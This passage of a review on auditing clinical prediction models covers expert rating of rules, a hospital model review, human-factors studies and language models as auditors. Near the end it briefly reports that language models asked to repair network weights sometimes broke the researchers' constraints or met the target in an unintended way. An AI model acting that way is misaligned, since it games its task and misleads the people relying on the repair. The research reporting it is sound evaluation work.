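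The simplest way to use the scores is to drop the most suspect rules and refit the weights of the rest. Gennatas and colleagues call this the hard version. In their soft version every rule stays, but the disputed ones get smaller weights. The program chooses the weights aₖ that minimise

Σ L(yᵢ, F(xᵢ)) + λ Σ (1 + γ |Oₖ − Eₖ| / (σₖ + 4σₘₐₓ)) aₖ²

The first part adds up the prediction errors, as in the lasso. The second part penalises large weights, and because it squares them, it shrinks them without setting them to zero. γ controls how much extra penalty a disputed rule gets, and at γ = 0 the experts have no influence. σₘₐₓ is the largest standard deviation for any rule, and adding four times σₘₐₓ limits the effect of the experts' spread to a fifth of the extra penalty. If σₘₐₓ were 1.06 in the children's study, the fraction would be 8.6 for Rule 45, 4.2 for the rule with a gap of 22 places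 and 3.2 for Rule 40, so the larger gap would again count for more. Digitale and colleagues used the plain scores, without this adjustment.

### What the disagreements revealed in intensive care

The 15 clinicians who rated the 126 intensive care rules worked in San Francisco and received 100 dollars each. Their ratings mostly agreed with the data. When the team sorted the rules into five groups by average rating, the death rate rose from each group to the next. The team then investigated the twelve rules on which the ratings and the data differed most, six in each direction, and traced three of these differences to faults in the data.

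One of the three rules covered patients with a fast pulse, a normal kidney test and a very low score on the Glasgow coma scale, which measures how well a patient responds. A low score normally means that the patient is deeply unconscious, and the clinicians rated the group as high-risk. The group ranked 43 places lower by observed death rate because the database gave the lowest possible score to patients on a breathing tube, whose responses staff could not assess. The database's maintainers confirmed this. In the later version of the records, 28% of the 1,236 patients with a score under 8 and no tube had died, against 19% of the 6,493 patients on a tube. A model trained on the faulty scores could underestimate the danger to unconscious patients in a hospital that records the score differently.

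The other two rules had cut-offs just above the average used to fill in missing oxygen ratios. A high ratio means the lungs are working well, so the clinicians rated both groups as low-risk. Among patients above the lower cut-off who had no tube, 4.6% died, in line with the clinicians' view. But about 60% of the patients above that cut-off had a tube, and 13% of those died, which raised the rate for the whole group to about 10%. Gennatas and colleagues credit Rich Caruana and Sarah Tan with pointing out earlier that filling gaps with the average can mislead a model in this way.

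A list of the most important features would not have exposed the problem. The oxygen ratio ranked first both in a model that predicted deaths and in one that predicted the clinicians' ratings, although the clinicians were thinking of lung function. The training records had no feature for the breathing tube, but the team could later predict who was on one from the other features with 97% accuracy.

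The team attributed six of the twelve gaps to mistakes by the clinicians. The clinicians had overrated the risk of being over 80 in two rules and underrated the risk from high blood urea or bilirubin in four, although earlier research had linked both to death. In the remaining three rules, they had overrated the danger of reduced consciousness with a slower pulse, which the team did not explain. The team therefore attributed twice as many of the largest gaps to the clinicians' mistakes as to faults in the data.

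The team may have judged the clinicians too harshly, though. In both rules about the very old, the typical oxygen ratio shown on the screen was 332.6, exactly the average used to fill in missing measurements. Many of these patients therefore had no measurement and were probably breathing without a tube, which may partly explain why so few of them died.

### Accuracy after dropping the disputed rules

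Gennatas and colleagues next removed rules in order of disagreement, measured by the plain gap in ranks, and tested each shortened model on three sets of records. Removing rules lowered the AUC on held-out patients from the original data. Removing the most disputed rules raised the AUC on the recoded records of the same patients and on new patients from 2008 to 2012. When the team kept only the 53 least disputed rules, accuracy fell on these two sets as well.

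A model with too few rules is crude, even if experts approve of every rule. The team suggests asking clinicians about all roughly 2,000 candidate rules, so that approved rules could replace the dropped ones. At the pace of the original survey, this would take each clinician about 11 hours.

The shortened models also needed less training data. Without the more disputed rules, accuracy on the later database levelled off at about 400 training patients, compared with about 800 for the full set of rules. The advantage disappeared when the team both trained and tested the models on the later database, which suggests that the clinicians' ratings helped with the change in the data but did not improve the rules in general.

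The soft version gave similar results. On the original data the best model had no penalty, while on the recoded and later data a positive γ improved accuracy. This improvement is better evidence of the experts' contribution than the results of dropping rules, because the model with γ = 0 has the same kind of penalty without the ratings. The test was still narrow, because all the patients came from a single hospital and the recoded records included the patients whose data had trained the model. It shows how well the rules survive a change in coding, but provides little evidence about how they would survive a change of hospital.

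### Children on breathing tubes

Digitale and colleagues used data on 1,436 periods on a breathing tube among 1,092 children in two intensive care units. They cut each period into four-hour windows and predicted for each window whether the child would come off the tube 12 hours later and stay off it for at least 48 hours. They trained on 80% of the data from one unit, held out the other 20%, and used the second unit as an external test set. The experts were 12 senior doctors, 7 doctors in specialist training, 4 nurses and 2 respiratory therapists. Half of them finished the survey within 20 minutes.

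The ratings agreed fairly well with the data, and a linear fit on the ratings explained 66% of the variation in success rates between rules. The team then tried the soft version and six hard versions.

| Model | AUC, same unit | AUC, other unit | Gain in other unit (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 46 rules | 0.817 | 0.791 | |
| Disputed rules shrunk | 0.812 | 0.796 | 0.005 (−0.002 to 0.011) |
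| 1 rule dropped | 0.814 | 0.797 | 0.006 (0.001 to 0.011) |
| 3 rules dropped | 0.814 | 0.799 | 0.007 (0.002 to 0.013) |
| 5 rules dropped | 0.813 | 0.797 | 0.006 (0.0004 to 0.012) |
| 7 rules dropped | 0.810 | 0.797 | 0.006 (−0.0004 to 0.012) |
| 10 rules dropped | 0.808 | 0.795 | 0.003 (−0.003 to 0.010) |
| 11 rules dropped | 0.808 | 0.796 | 0.004 (−0.002 to 0.011) |

As in the adult study, there was a small loss in performance on the unit where the model was trained and a small gain on the other unit. The best version gained 0.007, which Digitale and colleagues call "unlikely to be clinically meaningful". They attribute the small gain to how similar the two units' patients were. Both units also belong to the same academic medical centre and use the same brand of record software, so there may have been little for the experts to correct.

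After the team dropped only Rule 45, the model already showed nearly four fifths of the best gain. Even that gain may not come entirely from the experts, because the original model used the lasso to set its weights, while all the expert versions used the squared penalty. The published comparison doesn't include a model that keeps all 46 rules and changes only the penalty, or one with the same number of rules dropped at random.

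### The most disputed rule

Rule 45 covered children who had been on the tube for exactly 12 hours and were slightly less sedated than average. It excluded those whom staff had recently recorded as unfit for a trial of breathing on their own. The experts thought a child covered by the rule had a better than average chance of coming off the tube successfully 12 hours later. None of the covered children in the training data came off successfully in that time. The success rate was 0.2 in the held-out data from the same unit and 0.4 in the other unit.

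The later rates seem to support the experts. Most windows end with the child still on the tube, so the average success rate must be low. If each successful removal counts once, the average is about 0.02, and rates of 0.2 and 0.4 would put the group far above it, where the experts had placed it.

But the experts may have been right for the wrong reason. Digitale and colleagues suspect that they took the 12-hour figure to describe a child whom doctors already considered ready, when it meant only that the child was on a tube at that moment. The data also counted a child as a failure if nobody tried to remove the tube. So the experts were probably judging whether removal would work, while the data largely recorded when doctors chose to try it.

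These rates are based on few cases. Each period on a tube has only one 12-hour point, so the rule could cover at most 940 cases in training, 233 in the held-out data and 263 in the other unit, and its other conditions reduced these numbers further. The success rate had already risen from zero to 0.2 within the first unit. The team split that unit's data by date, so practice may have changed in the meantime, or the zero may have been partly luck. Either way, recounting the rule on the held-out cases would have revealed the problem without any experts.

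### Letting experts edit the rules

Experts can change rules as well as rate them. *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that warns of dangerous falls in blood pressure or blood oxygen, trained on second-by-second monitoring of 1,702 intensive care patients in Guangzhou. A random forest produced 3,198 rules, the lasso cut them to 389, and a review by three clinicians helped reduce them to 180.

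The clinicians scored each rule from 1 (poor fit with clinical knowledge) to 3 (strong fit). The team dropped a rule for implausibility only if its average score was 1 and its accuracy on the training data was in the lowest third. This is a weak defence against misleading rules, because a rule like the asthma one, implausible but accurate on the training data, would have stayed. This test could have removed at most about 130 of the 389 rules, but the team removed 209. The team also excluded rules that required the same vital sign to rise and fall at once, which may account for the rest.

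A panel of 15 experts looked at the cases that had triggered each remaining rule and voted on which conditions to change or add. A program then reset the cut-offs. The team measured the results with the F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of events the system catches, and is 1 when both are perfect. On held-out patients from Guangzhou, F1 was 0.48 for the forest, 0.52 for the 389 rules and 0.56 for the edited system. On American intensive care records, the edited system scored 0.53 and the forest between 0.20 and 0.48, depending on how the team set its alarm threshold. The forest with the best threshold gave earlier warnings, typically 40 minutes before an event, compared with 20 for the edited system.

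The American result does not show how much the expert review added, because the paper gives no American score for the 389 rules before the review. In both countries, clinicians also helped decide which episodes counted as events, so the test partly measured whether rules edited by clinicians agreed with clinicians' judgement.

In an older experiment, reviewers could see the scores as they worked. *A Study on Interaction in Human-In-The-Loop Machine Learning for Text Analytics* (Yang, Kandogan and colleagues, 2019) tested RulesLearner, a tool for choosing and editing rules that find contract sentences about communication. The training sentences came from 149 IBM contracts and the test sentences from 11 contracts of other companies. Four engineers started from machine-made rules, and two wrote their own.

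Among the engineers given machine-made rules, the best reached an F1 of 0.55 on the other companies' contracts, compared with 0.36 to 0.44 for a neural network. Another engineer's rules scored 0.78 on the IBM contracts but only 0.11 on the others. Yang and colleagues suggest that this engineer, who had not worked on this kind of sentence before, relied on the training score, which the tool displayed throughout. The study had only six participants, so this evidence is anecdotal. The highest score on the other companies' contracts, 0.56, came from one of the two engineers without machine-made rules, who had more than ten years' experience.

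### Can experts tell which rules will fail?

A higher score after deletion is only indirect evidence, because it shows that a model did better without a set of rules but not whether each of those rules had changed or whether the rules the experts favoured still held. A more direct test for an audit would check whether rules with a larger gap between experts and data change more in a new hospital. Neither Gennatas and colleagues nor Digitale and colleagues report that comparison across their rules, and no other published study appears to have made it. The closest evidence is the later success rates for Rule 45, which cover only that rule.

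An analyst could run the test on the adult data. Gennatas and colleagues say they have posted the clinicians' rankings with their code, and researchers can get access to the patient records after a training course. For each of the 126 rules, the analyst would calculate the death rate of patients who fit the rule, in both the original and the new group, and check whether the rates had changed most for the most disputed rules.

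The original rates would have to come from held-out patients, because rates on the training data are partly due to chance and tend to move towards the average in any new sample. The experts' answers don't reflect that chance, so they will usually be less extreme. If the rates came from the training data, disagreement between them and the experts would therefore predict change even if the experts had no idea which rules would fail elsewhere.

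Research on features gives some reason for doubt. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested the related idea that features which cause an outcome should predict it more reliably in new places, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* For 16 tasks, including predicting income, diabetes and hospital deaths, they used published research and advice from a medical practitioner to choose the features that most clearly had a causal effect. They then trained some models on only those features and others on all the features. In every task, the models with all the features were more accurate on new groups or places, and their accuracy dropped no more than that of the causal-only models.

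For hospital deaths, the strict selection kept 5 of 7,491 features. This is harsher than dropping a few suspect rules and closer to what Gennatas and colleagues did when they kept only 53 rules. Both results suggest that keeping only what experts endorse discards too much useful information.

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) examined individual features in three of the tasks, using plots from the same study. Many of the features chosen as causal, including race and place of birth in the income data, were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most between places. For many of the other features, that relation barely changed. The causal labels may have been wrong, or hidden confounders may have differed between places. Machlanski and colleagues chose these three tasks because the causal models had done especially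 badly on them, so the pattern may be weaker in the other 13.

They also ran a simulation in which one feature caused the outcome and several others were only linked to it. The model with all the features predicted better when those links stayed the same in the new data, but the model with only the causal feature predicted better when they reversed. So even a correct judgement about causes helps only if the other relations change in the target setting, and an expert on the disease may not know whether they do.

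### Choosing how many rules to drop

Developers can use the expert ratings to rank the rules from most to least suspect, but they must still decide how many to drop. They normally make such choices by trying several values and keeping the one that scores best on held-out data. That method fails here if the held-out data come from the same source as the training data, because removing a misleading rule can lower the score on those data, as it might have done with the asthma rule.

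In the children's study, dropping no rules works best on the held-out cases from the first unit, while dropping three works best on cases from the second. Gennatas and colleagues point out that with enough data from one source, the usual tuning will set the weight of the experts' opinion to zero.

The problem also arises outside expert ratings. Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026), in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, trained models on eight large datasets with up to about ten million cases each. When they tuned the models on data like the training data, adding more cases improved accuracy on familiar data but worsened it on later or otherwise different data in several of the datasets. Neural networks were affected more than boosted trees. When they instead tuned the models on data that had shifted in a similar way to the final test data, accuracy on the test data generally held steady or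 improved.

Choosing the cut-off properly therefore requires three sources of data: one to learn the rules, one to choose the cut-off and one to measure the result. Digitale and colleagues had only two, so they reported all their versions without choosing between them. Quoting the gain of 0.007 as the effect of the method means picking the best of seven results after seeing the scores, and the interval from 0.002 to 0.013 is not adjusted for that.

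A second source may not resolve the question either, since it and the target setting may differ from the first source in different ways. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) examined this problem by comparing two methods of choosing settings for image classifiers. One used a score on all the available sources mixed together. The other took the best 16 of 64 settings by that score, then picked the one that did well and consistently when each source in turn was left out of training. On 14 new targets, the second method was better by 0.097 percentage points on average, with an interval from −0.685 to 0.960. It did better on five targets and worse on nine, with differences ranging from a gain of 2.7 points to a loss of 4.3. Image classifiers are very different from rule ensembles, but an auditor with records from one extra hospital would face the same difficulty.

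An auditor without suitable data can still use the ranking to decide which rules to investigate first, and drop or repair a rule only after finding out why the experts disagree with it. For the coma scores, the auditor would correct the scores of patients with breathing tubes and retrain the model, which would keep the useful information in the score. Deleting the disputed rule would leave every other rule that used the score relying on the wrong values.

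### When the experts share a mistake

Averaging the ratings of many experts reduces their individual errors but not any error they share. Suppose each rating is the right answer plus a shared bias b and a personal error with a standard deviation of σ. The average of n ratings then has an error of b plus a random part of size σ/√n. With 15 clinicians, the random part shrinks to about a quarter of σ, but b does not change. The spread of the ratings depends only on σ, so it is small when the experts agree on a wrong answer. Dividing the gap between the model and the experts by that spread then makes the rule look more suspect than it would if the experts had been unsure.

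Digitale and colleagues think this may have happened with time on the tube. Two of their most disputed rules covered children who had been on a tube for far longer than average, and the experts may have given too much weight to the long stay. Most children eventually come off the tube successfully, and a longer stay does not always make failure more likely. In such a case the rule learned from the data may be sound, and the method would wrongly penalise it.

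When Digitale and colleagues used only the senior doctors' answers, eight of the eleven most disputed rules stayed the same and the gains in accuracy were similar. But all the experts worked in the two units that had supplied the data, and the clinicians in the adult study all came from one university. People who trained and work together may well share blind spots, so a more varied panel may help.

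The method also misses rules that the experts and the data agree on but that will fail elsewhere. For example, doctors at a hospital that tests only patients who look ill would agree that a missing blood test means lower risk, so the gap would be close to zero and the rule would pass. In the surveys, experts judged how likely an outcome was in a group compared with the whole sample. They were not asked whether the answer would be the same in a particular other hospital, which an auditor needs to know.

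## Reviewing a whole model, and the errors reviewers make

A survey of experts produces a ranked list of suspect rules, but somebody still has to decide which rules the model will keep. In a full review, a small team makes that decision for every rule. *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022) describes such a review at the University Hospital Münster in Germany and reports the mistakes the reviewers noticed themselves making.

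### Three reviewers and 85 terms

The Münster model is an explainable boosting machine, a type of additive model, that predicts whether a patient who leaves intensive care will return or die within three days. This happened after 5.7% of the 15,589 stays in the data, which cover 2006 to 2019. The records gave 1,423 features, too many to review, so a program chose 80 curves and then five two-feature terms.

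The reviewers were a senior physician from the intensive care units, a senior physician in charge of the department's data systems, and the developer of the model. They agreed in advance on four problems to look for. For each term, they agreed on what it showed, which of the problems it had, and then whether those problems justified removing it. The review took four hours, or about three minutes per term, compared with 20 seconds per rule in the survey of intensive care clinicians. The team found problems in 33 terms, sometimes more than one per term, and removed 18 of these terms.

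| Problem | Terms with the problem | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduces unfair differences in health care | 0 | 0 |
| Reflects an artefact of how the hospital produced the data | 8 | 6 |
| Contradicts medical knowledge | 13 | 6 |
| Has no clear meaning | 17 | 10 |

The review's most useful discovery was a problem nobody had raised before, involving a blood test that measures how long blood takes to clot. One curve lowered the predicted risk for patients whose slowest clotting time in the last three days was between 82.5 and 115.5 seconds. Using histograms of the values, the team found that the measuring procedure had changed in 2019. The low risk came from the way the hospital used to run the test for heart surgery patients, so the team removed all five curves based on the test.

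### Where the gain in accuracy came from

The team set aside the two most recent years of data for validation and final testing. Its main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is the average share of alarms that are correct as the alarm threshold drops to catch more of the patients who return or die. Guessing would score about 0.06. The ± figures are standard deviations over five ways of splitting the data by time.

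| Version of the model | Precision-recall area | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,423 curves | 0.151 ± 0.028 | 0.652 ± 0.034 |
| 80 curves | 0.130 ± 0.021 | 0.681 ± 0.026 |
| 80 curves and 5 two-feature terms | 0.113 ± 0.018 | 0.646 ± 0.010 |
| 67 curves left after the review | 0.119 ± 0.020 | 0.680 ± 0.025 |

Most of the apparent gain in the last two rows came from dropping the five two-feature terms, although Hegselmann and colleagues write that the review improved accuracy on the held-out data. The 80 curves had already reached an AUC of 0.681 before anyone reviewed them. The reviewers removed 13 of those curves, which left the AUC almost unchanged and lowered the precision-recall area from 0.130 to 0.119. Both changes are smaller than the spread between the splits, so they may be due to chance.

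The model's five two-feature terms were its most important terms, and the program had chosen them by their performance on the validation data. The reviewers deserve some credit for rejecting them, but they did so because doctors rarely think about such combinations and could not work out what they meant for patients. A ban on two-feature terms would have had the same effect without a review.

Removing the five clotting curves should have helped, because the final test data probably date from 2019, when the new procedure was already in use. The paper gives no score for removing these curves alone, but the effect was probably small, since together they accounted for only about 6% of the model's total importance.

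The team also reports an "external validation" on 19,108 intensive care stays in Boston, with an AUC of 0.760. However, it first retrained the model on the Boston data, which produced new curves and kept only the list of features from Münster. The result shows that those features are useful in Boston too, but not that the reviewed curves are correct there. To test the curves, the team would have had to apply them unchanged to the Boston patients. If it had also applied the 18 rejected terms, it could have checked whether those were the ones that fail there.

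### Invented explanations

The Münster reviewers noticed that they tended to explain curves without clear evidence. This is easy because a plausible story exists for almost any pattern. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, trained a linear model to predict which defendants would break the terms of their release before trial. A violent charge lowered the predicted risk, and a participant in the study thought it should raise it. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may restrain themselves after a serious crime because the consequences can be dire.

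Another possible explanation is that judges release someone charged with violence only when everything else about the case looks safe. Because the data cover only released defendants, the rule could then fail in a court that releases more people, much as the asthma rule would fail for patients at home. Both explanations sound reasonable, but the first is a reason to keep the rule and the second is a reason to remove it, so a reviewer who accepts whichever comes to mind first still doesn't know whether the rule will hold.

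Some curves can be explained only by the fitting method. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared several algorithms for training additive models and found that equally accurate models can have different or even contradictory curves. Before trying to explain a dip in a curve, a reviewer should therefore check whether it also appears when a different algorithm fits the same data.

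### Deferring to the model and drawing the line

The Münster reviewers also relied more on the model when they understood it less. They found it hard to justify removing an obscure curve and tended to assume the program had detected something useful. Seven of the 17 terms with no clear meaning stayed in the model. In an audit, an obscure rule should get less trust, because nobody can explain why it should hold elsewhere. Many of the difficult curves used quantities that doctors seldom consider, such as how much a measurement had varied over a day. Hegselmann and colleagues suggest letting clinicians choose understandable features before training begins.

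The hardest part was deciding when a problem justified removing a curve. Most curves had at least a trace of one of the four problems, so the team removed a curve only if the problem was clear and affected many patients. Hegselmann and colleagues call this rule vague and expect that different reviewers would often disagree. One figure shows two curves, one for the share of red cells in the blood and one for variation in carbon dioxide, as examples of removed curves, but the full list of terms marks both as kept.

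Reviewers who count the affected patients also neglect groups that are rare in the old data but common in the target setting. Seven of the 13 terms that contradicted medical knowledge stayed in the model. The asthma rule might well have been kept in such a review too, since it contradicted medical knowledge but applied to only a minority of patients.

### Seeing a model's workings and noticing its mistakes

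The observations from Münster come from one team on one occasion. Larger experiments have tested whether people who can see how a model works are better at noticing its errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 people in four experiments to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some participants saw the weight the model gave to each feature.

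The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The experiments used this apartment to test whether people would detect the error. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see the model's weights corrected the price less than those who could not. Seeing the weights did help people predict the model's output when it used only two features. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same results.

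Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the odd layout of the apartment. In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they knew there was a model, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights disappeared. Because this compares separate experiments, something else may have caused the difference. The fourth experiment gives stronger evidence, because the researchers randomly assigned 800 people to see or not see a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning helped people correct the price, and among those who received it, seeing the weights no longer made a detectable difference.

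The participants were members of the public judging one apartment at a time, so the results apply more directly to people who use a model than to people who audit one. The researchers did something closer to an audit. They saw from the weights that the model would overvalue bathrooms, then invented apartments that would expose the fault. They note that this would have been harder with a model they could not read. An auditor can likewise read a rule first and then look for cases that would make it fail.

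### Overtrust among data scientists

People who build models for a living also miss faults. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model that predicts who earns more than 50,000 dollars a year and a tool for inspecting it. Six used an additive model with readable curves, and five used SHAP, a tool that estimates how much each feature contributed to the predictions of a more complex model. The researchers prepared six problems and asked a question about each. They counted a problem as found if the participant expressed any confusion or suspicion, or a wish for more testing.

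| Problem | Participants who found it |
|---|---|
| The model is trained on 1994 data and may not suit today's | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty misclassified cases are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| The average age, 38, replaces the true age of some high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Two features record the same information | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours are in arbitrary groups | 3 of 11 |
| Three names stand for the same kind of employer | 1 of 11 |

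Participants found about two and a half of the six on average. The false ages produced a sharp spike in predicted income at 38, but seven people raised no concern, even though the question was about age and income. One of them said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Nearly all the participants identified the old data as a problem, because the researchers asked them directly whether the model would work on current data. With so few participants, this result only hints that reviewers should answer a specific question about the target setting for every rule. If they are asked only general questions about a curve, they have to think of the target setting themselves.

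Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the feature names in some charts so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions, and they rated the model about as ready for use as the others did. About two thirds of all participants rated it as ready. Only 1.9% could accurately explain the scale on which the curves show a feature's effect, although everyone had access to a tutorial. More experienced participants tended to read the charts more accurately and to rate the model as less ready.

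### Which kinds of complexity slow readers down

How long it takes to follow a rule depends on how the rule is written. Lage, Chen and colleagues measured this in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), using invented rules about aliens' diets and medicines so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. They varied the length of the rule set, the number of new concepts it introduced, and how often it repeated terms.

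New concepts slowed readers the most, by up to about 20 seconds per answer. Greater length added about 10 seconds, and repeated terms added a few seconds at most. Readers also took longer when the rule set defined a concept separately and referred to it by name than when each rule spelled it out. If this also applies to auditors, a rule containing "over 70 with a fever" is easier to review than one containing "risk group B", with the group defined elsewhere. The invented terms were unfamiliar to everyone, though, and a doctor may well read "sepsis" faster than a list of its signs.

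None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy, perhaps because Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed. The type of question mattered more. Auditors constantly have to say whether swapping one feature would change the model's answer, and participants took longer on these questions, and usually made more errors, than when they had to work out the model's answer for a given case.

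These results probably understate how hard the tasks are for the general public. The analysis included only 367 of the 900 participants, mainly because the others had not answered a set of three practice questions correctly. The experiments also measured only whether people could follow the rules, and a reviewer can follow a rule without noticing that it is wrong.

### Judging unfamiliar cases

An audit assumes that people know something about new cases that the model has not learned. Liu and colleagues tested how well people do on such cases in three prediction tasks with 1,296 participants each. In the two tasks about crime, they trained the models only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, so younger defendants were unfamiliar. The third task was to guess a person's profession from a biography, and the unfamiliar biographies were shorter than any in the training data. The table shows the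 percentage of correct answers by people without help and by the models on the same cases.

| Task | People, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the terms of release | 60.9 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 55.0 |
| Reoffending within two years | 60.0 | 65.5 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| Profession | 63.5 | 84.1 | 68.4 | 76.6 |

In the tasks about crime, people roughly caught up with the models on unfamiliar cases, but only because the models' performance fell more than people's did. Other participants received explanations of the model during training, and some of them also saw its predictions and explanations while answering. These groups did worse than the model alone on familiar cases and never did significantly better than it on unfamiliar ones.

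More encouragingly, when the models for the crime tasks were wrong, people were less likely to give the same wrong answer on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones. This was also true of participants who received no help from the model, so it reflects their own judgement of the defendants and does not show that reading the model helped. Auditors therefore have a reason to collect people's own judgements separately.

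Liu and colleagues also tried an interactive display in which participants could change a feature and watch the prediction change. The display did not make them more accurate, although many found it useful. In the tasks about crime, those who used it were more likely to name age and race as important, and less likely to name the features that mattered most to the model. The participants were not experts, and a judge or probation officer might do better.

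### Language models as reviewers

Language models can read far more rules than a person can, without tiring. Several studies from 2026 tested how well they do parts of a reviewer's job. The most basic part is to work out what a model does from its printed form. *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving GPT-4o, already an old language model by then, the text of a fitted model and asking questions with known answers, such as what that model would predict for a particular case. GPT-4o passed 69% of 157 tests for ordinary linear regression and 66% for a small decision tree, but only 17% for TabPFN, a neural network for tables of data.

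The researchers also had coding agents design new types of model that language models could read more easily, and one of these scored 80%. A current language model would probably do better on all of them. Like people, the language model could have trouble working backwards from an output to an input. In one example, it correctly predicted the output of a linear equation but could not find the input that would give a certain output, although it had all the numbers it needed.

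A reviewer also has to notice when a rule makes no sense. *From Residuals to Reasons* (2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes readable corrections to another model's predictions. The researchers swapped the feature names in 100 corrections so that the wording no longer matched the data. Two human raters, neither an expert in the subject, flagged 80 of the 100 as inconsistent with the true features. Individual language models flagged between 55 and 69. The language models also rated the system's normal corrections somewhat higher than the human raters did. Using several language models may not solve the problem, because they were trained on similar text and may miss the same errors. The paper acknowledges this and treats agreement among the models only as a sign of consistency.

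*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) reports a more complete test, in which a language model audited 24 clinical models with planted flaws, three times each, without being told what was wrong. It could submit patients and see the predictions, but could not look inside the models. It found the planted flaw in 96% of the runs and almost always put it first on its list. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the result amounts to 23 of 24 models, with a Wilson interval of 80% to 99%.

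Some of its other findings did not hold up. Most of these were small effects rather than inventions, including steps that really were in the models, with a median size of 0.15 in log odds, which multiplies the odds by about 1.16. A human reviewer would still have to sort through them. A script written for the purpose also found nearly every planted flaw.

The same researchers checked the unexpected relationships that the language model had reported against the records of later patients. This is closer to what an audit needs, because it tests patterns on new data. About one in nine held, which is twice the rate for random pairs of features but lower than the rate for a shorter list of candidates from an ordinary regression. Finding a planted fault is evidently much easier than telling which learned patterns will hold in new data.

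*Computation, not weight access* (2026) found that language models auditing clinical neural networks reported the networks' noise as faithfully as the structure the researchers had planted. Their reports described what the networks did, but this does not establish whether it was true of patients. Simple scripts did as well once a person knew what kind of problem to look for, so the advantage of a language model is that it can plan the search itself. Language models were less reliable at repairs, and when asked to change a network's weights, they sometimes broke the researchers' constraints or met the target in an unintended way. An auditor could therefore use a language model to list things to check, but should leave the decision about each rule to people and test any repair separately.

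### Making a review more reliable

The Münster team fixed its criteria in advance but did not specify how serious a problem had to be to justify removal. Hegselmann and colleagues suggest that reviewers could set more specific rules if the model had a clear use. For example, they could agree to remove any curve that changes the log odds by more than 0.3 for a group they expect to treat in the new hospital, unless they can confirm the reason for the change. Nobody appears to have tested whether stricter criteria lead to better decisions, but such criteria would at least reveal when reviewers depart from them.

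To guard against invented explanations, reviewers can write down what they expect before they see a curve, as the clinicians in the rating surveys in effect did. The apartment experiments provide some support for this, since people who made their own estimates first were not misled by seeing the weights. When a reviewer offers an explanation, the team can ask what else would be true if it were correct, and an explanation that gives them nothing to check is a weak reason to keep a rule. For instance, if judges release only the safest people charged with violence, these defendants should have fewer previous convictions than other released defendants.

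It also helps to have reviewers who did not build the model. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies and found a role of "model breaker", separate from the people who build a model and those who use it. The interviews show that the role exists, but not that it improves reviews. In Münster, the developer was one of the three reviewers and the team made its decisions together, so there is no way to tell how far they would have agreed on their own.

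If reviewers work separately, the auditor can measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of rules on which two reviewers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each reviewer removes 18 of 85 terms, and 11 of these are the same. They agree on 71 terms, or 84%. Two people who each removed 18 terms at random would agree on about 67%, so kappa is only 0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

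The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many faults both reviewers missed. If all their removals were justified, the second reviewer found 11 of the first reviewer's 18 faults, or 61%. If the second reviewer's own 18 removals were also 61% of all the faults, there are about 18 / 0.61, or 29. The two reviewers found 25 between them, so about four remain. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. The estimate is too low when some faults are obvious and others are hard for everyone to find, which is likely when the reviewers are colleagues with the same training.

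Planted faults can expose errors that all the reviewers share. The auditor adds false rules to the list, for example by turning a few curves upside down or swapping their feature names, and counts how many the reviewers catch. If they catch six of ten, the detection rate is 60%, with a Wilson interval from 31% to 83%, so ten planted faults give only a rough estimate. The auditor should also count how many sound rules the reviewers reject, because a team that rejects everything would catch every fault.

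The result of the test depends on which faults the auditor plants. In the study by Kaur and colleagues, between one and ten of the 11 participants found a given problem. An upside-down curve for age is easy to spot, but the asthma rule is harder because it came from real records and had a believable cause. A test with only obvious faults would therefore overstate how well reviewers find the ones that matter.

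## Why approving each rule does not approve the model

A reviewer can judge every rule in a model correctly and still approve a bad model, because most predictions depend on several rules. Rules that look sound individually can produce bad predictions in combination when they overlap, when their features are correlated, when their order matters, or when one feature changes the effect of another.

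### Rules that overlap

In an invented example, a rule ensemble starts every pneumonia patient at a risk of 11%, then adds or subtracts points of log odds. One rule adds 2 points for a systolic blood pressure under 60. Five others each subtract 0.6 for a reassuring sign: an age under 50, a normal temperature, a normal pulse, a normal breathing rate and no other illness. A doctor would probably approve each of the six rules. On its own, the blood pressure rule raises the risk from 11% to 48%. But a patient who meets all six conditions gets 2 − 3 = −1 point and a predicted risk of about 4%, so the model rates someone who may be in shock as safer than the average patient.

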